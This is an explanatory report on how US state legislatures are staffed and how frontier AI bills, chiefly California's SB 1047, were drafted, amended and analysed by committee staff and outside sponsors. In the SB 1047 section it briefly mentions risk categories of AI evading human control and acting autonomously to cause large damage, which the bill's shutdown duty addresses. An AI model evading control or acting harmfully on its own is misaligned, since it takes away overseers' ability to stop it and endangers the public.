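# US state legislative staff and the drafting of frontier AI bills

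## How state legislatures are staffed and how a bill is written

State legislatures make most of the law on everyday matters such as schools, insurance and housing. Since 2024 a few have also passed frontier AI bills, which put duties on the developers of the most capable and costly AI models, mainly to prevent catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The newest such law is from Illinois. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says it requires large developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks and hire independent auditors. Most of the law's duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

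Four bills make up the main line of this history:

- SB 1047, California: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- SB 53, California: Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.
- The RAISE Act, New York: Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025.
- SB 315, Illinois: Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three bills that became law very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a de facto national standard, because developers sell their models nationwide. A fairly small number of people in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield settled the wording of these laws, and most of them hold no elected office.

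### Who works for a legislature

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves the legislatures and counts their employees, classifies staff by whom they answer to. Williams's *Overview of Legislative Staff and Staffing Structures* defines nonpartisan staff as those who serve members of every party. Partisan staff serve a party's members as a group (caucus staff), a leader such as the Speaker (leadership staff) or a single legislator (personal staff). Personal staff may work in the capitol or in a district office. Committee staff study the bills that come before a committee. California calls them consultants, though they are ordinary employees of the legislature.

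In New York, the Assembly Speaker and the Senate Majority Leader hire the committee staff and can fire them, according to a study of the 1997–2001 sessions by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Assembly's analysts work in an office called Program and Counsel Staff, which reports directly to the Speaker. The office analyses only the bills that the sponsor or the leadership considers significant, according to the State Archives' description in SNAC's *New York (State). Legislature. Assembly. Program and Counsel Staff*, an archival catalogue entry.

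Legislatures also employ lawyers who turn requests into statutory text. They work in the Office of Legislative Counsel in California, the Legislative Bill Drafting Commission in New York and the Legislative Reference Bureau in Illinois. About 80 attorneys draft legislation in the California office, and they prepare virtually every proposal the Legislature considers, according to the office's recruiting page, *Rewarding Legal Careers*. The Illinois bureau's staff draft the vast majority of the state's bills and typically produce more than 27,000 documents every two years, according to the bureau's *About the Legislative Reference Bureau*.

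Both offices work for members of either party, and both treat the legislator as a client whose confidences they must keep. According to a California State Assembly guide, the state's drafters may not disclose a request that has not become public unless the person who made it consents. The drafting file would be the best evidence of who supplied a bill's wording, but it stays confidential, so anyone tracing the bill's origin has to work from interviews, public drafts and committee papers.

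### From an idea to a first text

Anyone can suggest a law, but only legislators and, in some states, their committees can introduce a bill (the main exception in New York is the governor, who may introduce budget bills). An outside group therefore has to find a legislator willing to sponsor its proposal. Big I NY, a trade association of insurance agents, describes its process in *How a Bill Becomes a Law* (2025). It works with its members to identify a problem, develops legislative language, and sends agents to explain the issue to prospective sponsors.

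"Sponsor" in that sentence means a legislator. In New York and Illinois, the sponsor is the member who introduces a bill and steers it. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) uses the word this way for Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, who carried SB 315. California calls that member the author. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a sponsor as the member, private individual or group who develops a measure and advocates its passage, though in everyday use the word nearly always means an outside group. When Californians say an advocacy group sponsored a bill, they mean the group helped to write it. "Outside sponsor" is a safer term for such a group.

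Once a member has agreed to carry the idea, the member or an aide sends a request to the drafting office. Capitol Weekly's *Legislative Counsel*, by the Sacramento lobbyist Chris Micheli, describes the next steps in California. The drafting attorney asks what the bill should achieve, researches existing law, works out which of the state's 29 codes the bill would change, outlines and writes it, and has colleagues read it. The attorney warns of constitutional problems and suggests other legal routes to the same goal, but does not advise on the politics and is not supposed to add ideas. A legislator may ask the attorney to consult an interested party or to start from an interest group's draft. Sometimes the attorney adapts another state's law. At the busiest points of the session, the attorney has to do all of this in less than a day.

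The state's lawyers write some bills, known as "unbacked" bills, before any legislator has committed to introduce them, according to KQED's *Details Fuzzy on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups*. Legislative staff and lobbyists told KQED that lobbyists obtained these drafts through legislators' offices, sometimes with little or no involvement from the legislator, and then looked for a member to introduce them. KQED's sources would not speak on the record, and the story concerns the 2013–14 session, so it is decent evidence that the practice existed but poor evidence of how common it was. KQED asked for the total number of unbacked drafts, but the Legislative Counsel's office refused to provide it.

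Illinois is more open about this. In January 2026 the director of its drafting bureau addressed a memo on how to request bills, *Procedures to Prioritize Service to GA Members and Staff* (Stivers, 2026), to members of the public and registered lobbyists. Under the memo, every request must be in a senator's or representative's name, and only members and legislative staff may ask for next-day work. The memo also urges requesters to bring a "predraft", their own version of the text, as close to final form as possible. Anyone who came without one in the first half of January risked missing the filing deadline, and the bureau might then suggest a shell bill, an almost empty bill that a later amendment fills.

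In an earlier, more detailed checklist, *Information Regarding the Submittal of Drafting Requests and Predrafts*, Stivers (2023) asks requesters for the names of people who can answer the drafters' questions and for any political considerations that may affect the drafting. If the language is related to another jurisdiction's law, requesters should cite that law, list the parts they want and state whether the Illinois version should work the same way. Borrowing is common enough to have its own line on the checklist, which is relevant to SB 315 because the bill closely follows the California and New York laws.

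New York's statute also allows for outside drafts. It requires the commission to "draft or aid in drafting or examine" bills when a member or committee asks (Justia, *2016 New York Laws*, 2016). Kellogg (2011) explains in *The New York State Legislature* that a sponsor who submits a finished draft may get only a check for accuracy and typing errors, while one who submits an idea gets legal research and a full text. In all three states, then, an outsider can write the first draft. The state's lawyers then work on it and the legislator has to approve the result, but neither step obliges anyone to reconsider the substance.

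### From introduction to the governor's desk

When a bill is introduced, its text becomes public and it receives a number. In California, the first page includes a digest in which the drafting office summarises how the bill would change existing law. The California Legislature sets a deadline early in the year for introducing bills. A member who has a subject but no text can meet it with a spot bill, which makes a trivial change to a relevant code section as a placeholder for substantive amendments. The member can also use an intent bill, which states what the member intends to legislate but omits the operative provisions. In New York, a bill has little chance of passing unless it has a sponsor in each house.

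A California bill then goes to one or two policy committees, and to the Appropriations Committee if it would cost the state money. Before each hearing, a consultant writes an analysis that explains the bill's effect on current law and often lists who supports and opposes it. For most bills, this analysis is the closest thing to a published independent check. It is also the main way the public can see the lobbying, because the Legislature does not post lobbyists' letters online. CalMatters (2026), a news organisation that tracks positions on every bill, has to rely on brief testimony at hearings and the positions recorded in the analyses. If a company sends a long, technical letter about a frontier AI bill, most readers will see only a consultant's short paraphrase.

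Committees can make their approval depend on changes, which gives consultants real influence over the text. The drafting office must write or approve every amendment. In Sacramento, an amendment the office did not draft is called "foreign". Most amendments come from the bill's author, who may have negotiated them with the committee or with opponents. Other members can offer amendments the author opposes, known as hostile amendments. An amendment can even delete the whole bill and insert a different subject, with or without the author's permission, which the Senate's glossary calls a hijack.

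Sponsors have more control over their bills in New York, and Kellogg describes the main sponsor's control as exclusive, with limited exceptions. The sponsor sends changes to the drafting commission, and each new version takes the next letter, so the third amended text carries a C. Any senator can still propose an amendment on the floor, according to a 2011 New York State Senate brochure. Committees used to do very little formal work on bills. The Brennan Center found that only 0.5% of the major bills the Assembly passed in 1997–2001, and 0.7% of those the Senate passed, had a hearing devoted to them. Hardly any had a committee report. These figures are more than twenty years old and practice may have improved, but they are a reason not to assume that every state documents its bills as thoroughly as California does.

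Both houses have to pass the same text. In California, if the second house amends a bill, the first must agree to the changes or ask for a conference committee, a small group from both houses that writes a single version. In New York, a bill has not passed if the Senate and Assembly versions differ by even one word. After a final proofreading, the bill goes to the governor, whose decision may already be fairly clear, as it was with SB 315 in Illinois. The Illinois House passed that bill unanimously on 27 May 2026, and Pritzker announced the same day that he would sign it, as reported by Varona (2026) in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*. The legislature sent him the bill on 26 June.

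California's governor can sign or veto a policy bill but cannot edit it; the power to strike out part of a bill covers only spending. New York's governor can in effect revise a bill after both houses have passed it, by negotiating a chapter amendment, a later bill that changes the new law on terms agreed in exchange for a signature. The governor formally has ten days to decide while the legislature is in session and thirty when it is not, but the clock starts only when the bill arrives. The legislature usually holds a bill until the governor asks for it, which can take months, and the governor's lawyers can ask for amendments during that time. *The Bill Passed*, by the open-government advocacy group Reinvent Albany, concludes that the rules for delivering bills effectively mean nothing for those the Senate passed first, because the Senate lets the governor set the timing. Some of the lobbying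 at that stage is publicly recorded in the "bill jacket", a file of memos and letters that the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process* recommends to researchers.

### Staff, bills and time

Some state legislatures fit the common picture of a part-time legislator with one aide, or none, who takes whatever text a lobbyist offers. NCSL groups legislatures by the time members spend on the job, their pay and the size of their staff, a combination that political scientists call legislative professionalism. Its *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021) puts California and New York among the four full-time legislatures, Illinois among the six "full-time lite" ones and Utah among the "part-time lite" ones. The table combines these categories with averages from *The State of State Legislatures*, a report by State Innovation Exchange, a group that supports progressive state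 legislators.

| Type of legislature | States | Time on the job, as share of full-time work | Staff per legislator | Bills introduced in 2021, average per legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, including lite | 10 | 84% | 7.9 | 5,373 |
| Hybrid | 26 | 74% | 4.6 | 3,002 |
| Part-time, including lite | 14 | 57% | 1.7 | 1,432 |

Congress has 36.7 staff per member, far more than the average in even the full-time state legislatures. But the averages hide how many staff the largest legislatures have. NCSL's latest staff census, from 2021, found more than 33,000 employees, nearly a quarter of them in New York, California and Pennsylvania, which had 2,000 to 3,000 each. California has 120 legislators, so it had between 17 and 25 staff per member. New York had 2,865 staff in 2015, or about 13 for each of its 213 members, after losing nearly 1,300 since 1988, according to the Levin Center's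 *State Oversight Report New York* (2021). Illinois, with 1,000 to 2,000 staff and 177 legislators, has between 6 and 11 per member. These totals include clerks, security officers and press secretaries, so considerably fewer people work on the substance of bills.

These legislatures lack time for each bill. Those with larger staffs also introduce more bills. Based on State Innovation Exchange's averages, full-time legislatures introduced about 4.5 bills per employee in 2021 and part-time ones about 6.2, a much smaller gap than the one in staff size. Congress introduced fewer than one bill per employee over two years.

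In California, for example, legislators introduced 4,821 bills in the 2023–24 session, or about 40 for each of the 120 members, based on the yearly counts in Micheli (2025), *Summary of California Bills Per Session and Actions Taken*. In 2025 alone they introduced 2,397, or about 20 each. The Legislature has since lowered its limit to 35 bills per member per two-year session, from 40 in the Senate and 50 in the Assembly, according to MultiState (2024), a government relations firm. The count fell in 2026, when California Globe found fewer bills by the February deadline than in any of the previous twenty years. The decline over the whole session is modest, however. California Target Book's *California Legislature* listed 4,262 Assembly and Senate bills for 2025–26 by July 2026, still more than 35 per member.

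Some other states have higher bill counts per legislator. MultiState counted 24,284 bills in New York in 2023–24 and 12,375 in Illinois, or about 114 and 70 per legislator. The New York figure overstates the number of separate proposals, because legislators often introduce the same bill in both houses. MultiState's method also gives a higher total for California (5,564) than Micheli's, so its figures are best compared with each other.

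Other legislative staff appear to carry a similar load. With 80 drafting attorneys and 2,397 bills, the average in 2025 was about 30 bills per attorney, not counting amendments, legal opinions and drafts that no one introduced. Nearly all of those bills had to be ready by 21 February. Committee workloads vary widely. That year, 42 bills went first to the Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and 137 to Senate Judiciary, according to Capitol Weekly's *Bill Volume of California legislative committees*. Neither count includes bills that went to another committee first.

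Public debate is shorter still. CalMatters (2025) calculated that legislators and witnesses spent an average of 32 minutes discussing each of the 1,657 bills that had at least one hearing in 2025. The tenth most debated bill, on junk food in schools, took 3 hours and 49 minutes. SB 53, California's first frontier AI law, passed in the same session and is not in the top ten, so it was discussed for no longer than that. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, also carried two of the top-ten bills, one on housing near transit and one on masks for immigration officers. Those two took a combined 11 hours and 40 minutes, and his small office had to prepare for all three.

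Technical knowledge is harder to count, because job titles are weak evidence of what people know. Williams's list of legislative staff roles includes bill drafters, fiscal analysts, librarians and sergeants-at-arms, but has no category for science or technology advisers. The chief information officers on the list run the legislature's own systems. California's drafting attorneys specialise by area of law, such as labour or health and safety. They check whether cross-references are correct, whether the language is ambiguous and whether the bill would achieve its stated purpose. A frontier AI bill also needs someone to judge how much computing power should bring a model under the law, or whether a proposed test can detect a dangerous ability. A lawyer can draft either provision correctly without knowing the answer. An aide or a legislator may have the training, but no post in the ordinary process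 guarantees it, and a bill's author who needs that knowledge by a February deadline will usually have to get it from someone outside the legislature.

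## SB 1047: how a senator's outline became a bill

SB 1047 grew out of conversations between people who worked on AI in San Francisco and their state senator, Scott Wiener. Wiener, a Democrat, was best known for housing bills, but he had also carried California's 2018 net neutrality law. In 2025 he told Lawfare, a legal news site, that people he trusted, including AI company employees and startup founders, had asked to talk to him about AI safety. He went to a series of dinners and salons, where people described what they were building but worried that the public's only protection from the risks was the companies' non-binding pledges. They wanted to explore legislation.

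The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, describes a more casual encounter. Someone asked the blogger's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She hadn't known that states had senators, and she worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. A few months later she heard that he had taken it to heart.

Wiener's own dates put the start of this work in early 2023, about a year before the bill had a full text.

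### The outline

On 13 September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener published SB 294, an intent bill. It was too late in the year for the bill to move through the Legislature, and he did not intend it to. He said in his office's release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, that printing legislative text was the best way to get comments on an idea. He planned to collect comments through the autumn and have a complete policy ready in January.

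The bill was less than three pages long, according to TIME. It covered models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power but didn't specify the amount. It called for liability for those who failed to take precautions, but didn't specify whether that meant companies or individual employees. Wiener told TIME he didn't want to prejudge these points. He also said no state agency could have enforced such a law the next day.

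The release mentions a broad range of experts in industry and academia, but names only one organisation that Wiener's office consulted, the Alignment Research Center. The nonprofit's founder, Paul Christiano, wanted AI companies to have clear policies for spotting and reacting to early signs of dangerous capabilities. The other outside supporters quoted are Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and Roy Bahat, head of the investment firm Bloomberg Beta. None of the three groups that later sponsored SB 1047 appears in the release.

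In February 2024, Wiener said in *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI* (Albergotti, 2024) that he had also discussed the bill specifically with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had made "quite a few changes" before introducing it. He said some of the people whose comments led to changes leaned towards accelerationism, the view that AI development should go as fast as possible. He did not list the changes or say whether the two companies supported the bill.

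### The sponsors and the staff

Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gave the fullest insider account in an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. Calvin said that Wiener published the intent bill and then looked for organisations that could help turn it into detailed legislation. Wiener approached the Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. All three became outside sponsors, and a California State Senate committee analysis lists them as such.

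The Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does technical research and published a well-known statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The Action Fund mainly contributed technical knowledge. Calvin said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a May 2024 podcast episode, that the Center had created the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help. US tax law limits how much a charity can lobby, and a separate organisation could lobby more.

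Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, cared most about who would benefit from AI. Its director, Teri Olle, attacked the dominance of "a handful of corporate actors" in the launch release and praised CalCompute, the bill's proposed public computing cluster. The bill also required AI developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and banned unlawful discrimination over access. That clause has little to do with catastrophic risk and fits Olle's concerns well, though no published account links it to her group.

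Encode Justice, a youth organisation led by Sneha Revanur, brought young campaigners. Revanur said the bill had "youth input embedded" in it but did not point to a provision. The group's contribution is clearer later in the campaign, when it recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill.

There is much less public information about Wiener's aides. Calvin told The Cognitive Revolution that the senator's legislative director, whom he did not name, had been closely involved, and that the sponsors gave technical advice while Wiener and the director made the final decisions. The host, Nathan Labenz, said someone in Wiener's office had contacted him before the recording and told him to expect many opportunities for amendments over the coming months. Before introduction, staff would have had to turn a year of comments from companies, researchers and campaigners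 into instructions for a drafting attorney, but no one has publicly described how they did it.

### From three pages to nineteen

The full text appeared on 7 February 2024 under a new number. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) ran to 19 printed pages, including the drafting office's digest. The table compares the bill with the September outline as Wiener's release and TIME described it.

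| | Outline, September 2023 | Introduced text, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above an unstated amount of computing power | More than 10^26 operations in training, or similar performance |
| Safety testing | Companies disclose their tests and how they would respond to warning signs | Developers try to rule out dangerous capabilities before training; if they can't, they follow a safety protocol and test afterwards |
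| Oversight | A "reviewing body", still to be chosen | A new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology |
| Enforcement | "Strong liability", with details undecided | Lawsuits by the Attorney General; penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers must be able to shut down a model promptly until they can rule out dangerous capabilities |
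| Cloud companies | Identity checks on customers buying enough computing power to train a frontier model | Similar checks, with records kept for seven years |
| CalCompute | A research cloud in the public university system | A public cloud arranged by the Department of Technology, if the Legislature funds it |

Most of the bill's structure was therefore public before Wiener, by Calvin's account, began looking for sponsors. The number, the safety determination, the shutdown duty and the new regulator were added between September and February.

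**The compute threshold** is the easiest to trace. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, about seven weeks after the outline came out. The order set 10^26 operations as the threshold for developers to report to the federal government, and Calvin confirmed that the bill used the same figure. Wiener had already chosen computing power as the trigger and took the number from the order. The bill's definition of a computing cluster also follows the order's almost word for word, including the network speed. KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* traces much of the bill to the order.

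Calvin defended the threshold of 10^26 operations by saying that the largest known models had used about 10^25, and that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used roughly 100 times as many as the one before. The threshold would therefore cover the next generation, whose abilities nobody knew, but not existing models. The drafters also covered models that used less computing power but could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. They probably did this because training becomes more efficient over time, so a fixed number alone would leave out increasingly capable models.

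Senator Scott Wiener's office said in its launch release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, that a model above the bill's threshold would cost more than $100 million to train and that startups would have no new obligations. But the bill as introduced had no cost threshold, so the promise to startups depended on an estimate of what 10^26 operations cost in early 2024, and on nobody matching the performance of a model trained with that many operations for less.

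**The safety determination** has a more complicated history. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities were those that would make certain disasters much easier to cause:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
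- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of comparable severity

Because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, the bill let a developer determine that a new model was safe by comparing it with an existing one. The new model had to be expected to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already determined to be safe, or than a smaller one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model, but had to protect it against theft, write a detailed safety protocol, test the model after training and put safeguards in place before releasing it. It also had to hold off on training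 or release if an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm remained.

Calvin said the first three kinds of harm follow the risk categories in Biden's order. He described the duties as the AI companies' own voluntary commitments turned into law, citing pledges made at the White House and in Seoul. The companies made the Seoul pledges in May 2024, too late to shape the February text. The White House pledges are a plausible source for the testing and cybersecurity duties. The safety protocol resembles Christiano's proposal, which Wiener's office had heard by September.

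None of these explains the clause requiring a formal finding of safety before training starts, under threat of perjury. It isn't in the September outline, and Wiener's launch release described the duty more mildly as "pre-deployment safety testing". Calvin says the sponsors put "technical meat on the bones" of the outline, and he seems to mean details like this. If any of the four clauses came from the Center for AI Safety, it was most likely this one, though the only evidence is the timing and the subject.

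The shutdown duty is the hardest to trace to a source. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model, every copy and every model derived from it, on all the machines in a person's possession or control. The safety protocol had to set out when the developer would do this, and cloud companies had to have their own emergency shutdown capability. Biden's order accounts for the worry behind the clause, since one of its risk categories was AI that evades human control. But Calvin does not say who proposed the shutdown requirement. It could have been a sponsor, Wiener's staff or someone who commented in the autumn.

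Accounts differ on where CalCompute came from. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits Economic Security with the idea and says someone "apparently" made a deal to combine the group's wish list with that of the AI safety groups. But the September release already includes CalCompute and says it builds on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. If Calvin has the sequence right, Economic Security joined after that. The group may have been talking to Wiener earlier, but the dated release, which points to Stanford, is better evidence than a hedged recollection. Wiener wanted CalCompute to go further than earlier public clouds, which he said had mainly served academic researchers. He told Albergotti that it would also give cheap or free computing power to people who were simply building models.

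### Who wrote SB 1047?

The best-known challenge to Wiener's authorship came from Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University. Ball wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks, drafted the bill "in all but name". According to Ball, the groups doing AI policy work after the release of ChatGPT came mostly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. He wrote that legislators relied on these groups because they were "the only ones who showed up". The US Senate then invited more than 150 people with competing views to a series of forums, and Ball thinks the groups' influence in Washington faded as a result. He argues that no similar correction took place in Sacramento.

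According to Calvin, the sponsors supplied technical detail for aims Senator Wiener had already set. He told 80,000 Hours that some legislators leave a lot to their staff and outside groups, whereas Wiener was "very deeply in the details" and wanted to understand and agree with the approach. Calvin had reason to say this, since a bill looks better when its elected author is in charge, but he also volunteered that his own organisation worked on the bill's language.

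Wiener has mostly defended the process. In Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), a podcast interview, he called it "very transparent". He said he had published the outline to get comments from large companies, startups, investors, academics and activists, and had engaged with anyone willing to engage with him. After the veto, his office quoted him in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* describing the bill as "crafted by some of the leading AI minds on the planet", and he has never claimed to have worked out the technical provisions alone.

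Both sides agree that outsiders wrote or shaped much of the technical language, but they disagree about whether Wiener was directing them. The September outline is good evidence that he was, at least on the broad design, because it predates his recruitment of the sponsors and already contained a compute trigger, safety tests, liability, checks on cloud customers and CalCompute. This counts against the strongest reading of Ball's charge, that the Center supplied the whole bill and the senator put his name on it. It doesn't rule out earlier influence, because Wiener had contacted the Center before the Action Fund existed and the date of that first conversation isn't public.

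Ball's broader point is stronger. Even without the Center, the outline drew on people who already thought that advanced AI could be catastrophic, as the quotations from Christiano and Grace show. An open call for comments partly answers this objection. But a three-page intent bill will mostly attract people who already follow the subject, and many of the investors and startup founders who later fought SB 1047 may not have known that the intent bill existed. Ball's remark about who showed up also fits Wiener's account that he was open to input. The remark suggests a legislator with too few sources of expertise as much as one controlled by a group.

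The public record shows who the official sponsors were, when each version appeared and what changed between versions, but not who first wrote a given sentence. The confidential drafting file might show whether a sponsor supplied the safety determination fully written or whether it was developed in exchanges with the state's attorneys. No draft from the months between September and February is public, so nobody outside the conversations held then can check Wiener's statement that he changed the bill in response to comments, or see whether OpenAI or Anthropic got something they asked for.

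### The money and the startup

Ball also traced grants from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker closely tied to effective altruism. It had given nearly $10 million to the Center for AI Safety and around $5 million to groups that campaign for more housing, Wiener's signature cause. About $500,000 of the housing money had gone to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, which became law in 2021. Ball concludes that Wiener had been in contact with effective altruists for years before SB 1047, and that it was no surprise when he shared their position on AI.

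The grants make it plausible that Wiener knew people in these circles. They are weak evidence about who wrote the bill, because a grant to a housing group doesn't show that anyone used the relationship to promote an AI law. Wiener says he became interested through AI workers and founders in San Francisco, which could have happened without the funder, though some of those people may well have been effective altruists.

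Hendrycks faced a more specific charge, that he could profit from a market he had helped to create. In July 2024 Brandon Gorrell of Pirate Wires, the news site that also published Ball's essay, reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a startup selling AI safety and security tools, while his organisation was sponsoring a bill that would make AI companies pay for outside audits. Gorrell also argued that Gray Swan's tools might end up setting the standard for compliance.

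Hendrycks replied that the audits would resemble an accounting firm's work, checking whether a company had done what it said but not whether its tests were good enough. He said Gray Swan had no plans to offer such audits. Gorrell answered that an auditor would still need test results, which Gray Swan's products could supply. The article needed two corrections, on who would choose the auditors and on the order of Wiener's contacts with the Center, but neither removed the basic conflict. A week later Gray Swan (2024) announced that it took no position on SB 1047 and would never become a compliance auditor. Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten puts the stake's value at about $20 million.

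Giving up the shares ended Hendrycks's financial interest in the company, but he had been building it while working on the bill. The introduced text gives the critics some support. It required a developer's tests to allow for outside experts modifying the model to bring out dangerous capabilities, which is work a security company could sell. It also required the Frontier Model Division to accredit private firms to certify that developers were following its standards.

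Wiener's September outline proposed audits by a reviewing body. The February text called only for developers to conduct their own audits, using third parties "as appropriate". The compulsory third-party audits at the centre of the charge, which would start in 2028, appear in a later California State Assembly analysis as one of the committee's own proposed amendments.

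## SB 1047: committee staff, company letters and the veto

After SB 1047 was in print, committee staff in both houses published detailed analyses of it. An analyst at the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), who signed as CK, wrote 38 pages for a hearing on 2 April. Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote 36 pages for a hearing on 18 June, including 15 pages of bill text with their committee's changes marked.

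### What the Senate analyst found

The Senate analyst restated the bill in 19 numbered points, so that senators could follow it without reading the statutory text. Dozens of AI bills were moving through the Legislature that spring, and the committee wanted them all to define artificial intelligence the same way. The analyst compared definitions from a state privacy agency, Congress, the federal standards institute NIST, the OECD and the European Union, then proposed one that the committee had worked out with Wiener and others.

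Most of the criticism concerned the terms that determined who the law would cover and what it would require. A model could come under the bill because of its performance rather than its computing power, and the analyst asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. The word "reasonable" appeared in so many of the standards that companies might struggle to interpret them. Developers also had to follow industry best practices, though the field had few settled ones. Wiener said he had left this open on purpose because nobody could yet list the right guidelines. The analyst still thought the language was arguably too vague, but offered no replacement and noted that Wiener had promised to keep working on it.

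### Two words left in by mistake

The analyst also found a plain drafting error in the definition of a covered model. The performance test covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Including the year was useful in this test because it kept the standard from rising as training became more efficient.

According to a footnote on page 3, "in 2024" had also stayed in the definition's first paragraph, which appears to be the computing-power test, although an earlier round of amendments should have removed it. Wiener agreed to take it out. The footnote gives no reason why the words mattered, but read literally, a test for models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 might cover only models trained that year. The bill had no urgency clause, so it could not take effect until January 2025. A court might well have treated the words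 as a drafting error, but a company with an expensive model would have had good reason to argue for the literal reading.

Finding this took no knowledge of AI, but someone had to compare the new text with what the last amendment was meant to do, and leftover wording is easy to miss that way. By June the performance test was gone from the definition, but another clause in Sharp and Tosney's marked-up text still directed developers to use the benchmarks "relevant under" that definition, which no longer mentioned any. Sharp and Tosney didn't comment on the mismatch, and their committee deleted the clause for other reasons.

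### An industry objection that made the bill stricter

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill required developers to find a model safe before training it, even though they couldn't know whether it was safe without training it. The Senate analyst rejected this argument because the bill's text only required developers to determine whether they could make the safety finding. The analyst expected that most couldn't and would train with safeguards instead.

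By May, Wiener had made the finding optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". SIIA (2024), a software trade association writing with its allies, called this largely a change of terminology. The Chamber repeated, almost word for word, its objection that the test was impossible. Sharp and Tosney were more sympathetic than its earlier readers, and agreed that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that didn't exist yet. They also saw little sense in exempting some very large models from a bill that assumed such models were risky. Their committee removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety protocol and assess the risks.

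The audit requirement has a similar paper trail. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wrote to the Senate committee that companies should not be "grading their own homework". The Senate analyst quoted the letter and suggested that Wiener consider outside audits. In June the Assembly committee made them mandatory from 2028. No document proves that one step led to the next, but the earliest request on record came from the Future of Life Institute, not the Center for AI Safety. This weakens the charge that the center, which is Dan Hendrycks's group, wrote the audit rule to create a market for his startup.

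### How staff weighed the two sides

Both analyses quote letters at length and end with lists of supporters and opponents. The Senate list has 41 supporters, counting the three sponsors, and many of them are AI safety groups or small technology companies. Its nine opponents are all trade or business associations. The June list has 19 opponents, plus two groups that would oppose the bill unless it was amended. Neither list names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, so legislators would have learned little from them about the views of the companies most likely to be regulated.

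When Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the threats the bill addressed "speculative fiction", the Senate analyst cited the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk and endorsements of the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. This is a fair reply to the claim that the risks have no basis in reality, but it is weaker as an independent check because the statement came from a sponsor's parent organisation. It is also not evidence that the bill's tests would work.

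Sharp and Tosney openly gave their own view of the bill. They began with a public letter from AI company employees warning about the technology, wrote that the bill's requirements "are not onerous", and called them the bare minimum Californians should expect.

### Loopholes and arithmetic in the Assembly

Sharp and Tosney borrowed several pages of background from the Senate analysis and spent their effort on the wording. They found four gaps:

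- **Computing clusters.** The definition of a developer excluded "a computing cluster", so a company that bought its own cluster to train a model might have claimed to be exempt.
- **Copies.** Derivative models escaped most duties, and an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. A developer could have copied its own model to other machines and avoided the law.
- **"Refrain".** The bill told developers to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. After consulting a dictionary, the analysts concluded that this arguably only required developers to try. Their committee changed it to a prohibition.
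- **Harms possible without AI.** The bill left out harms that would be about as easy to cause without the model. An autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree might have fallen outside it, because its maker could have picked up a knife.

They replaced the last exclusion with one for publicly accessible information, and admitted that this was imperfect. The new exclusion didn't deal with information that another advanced AI had originally put online.

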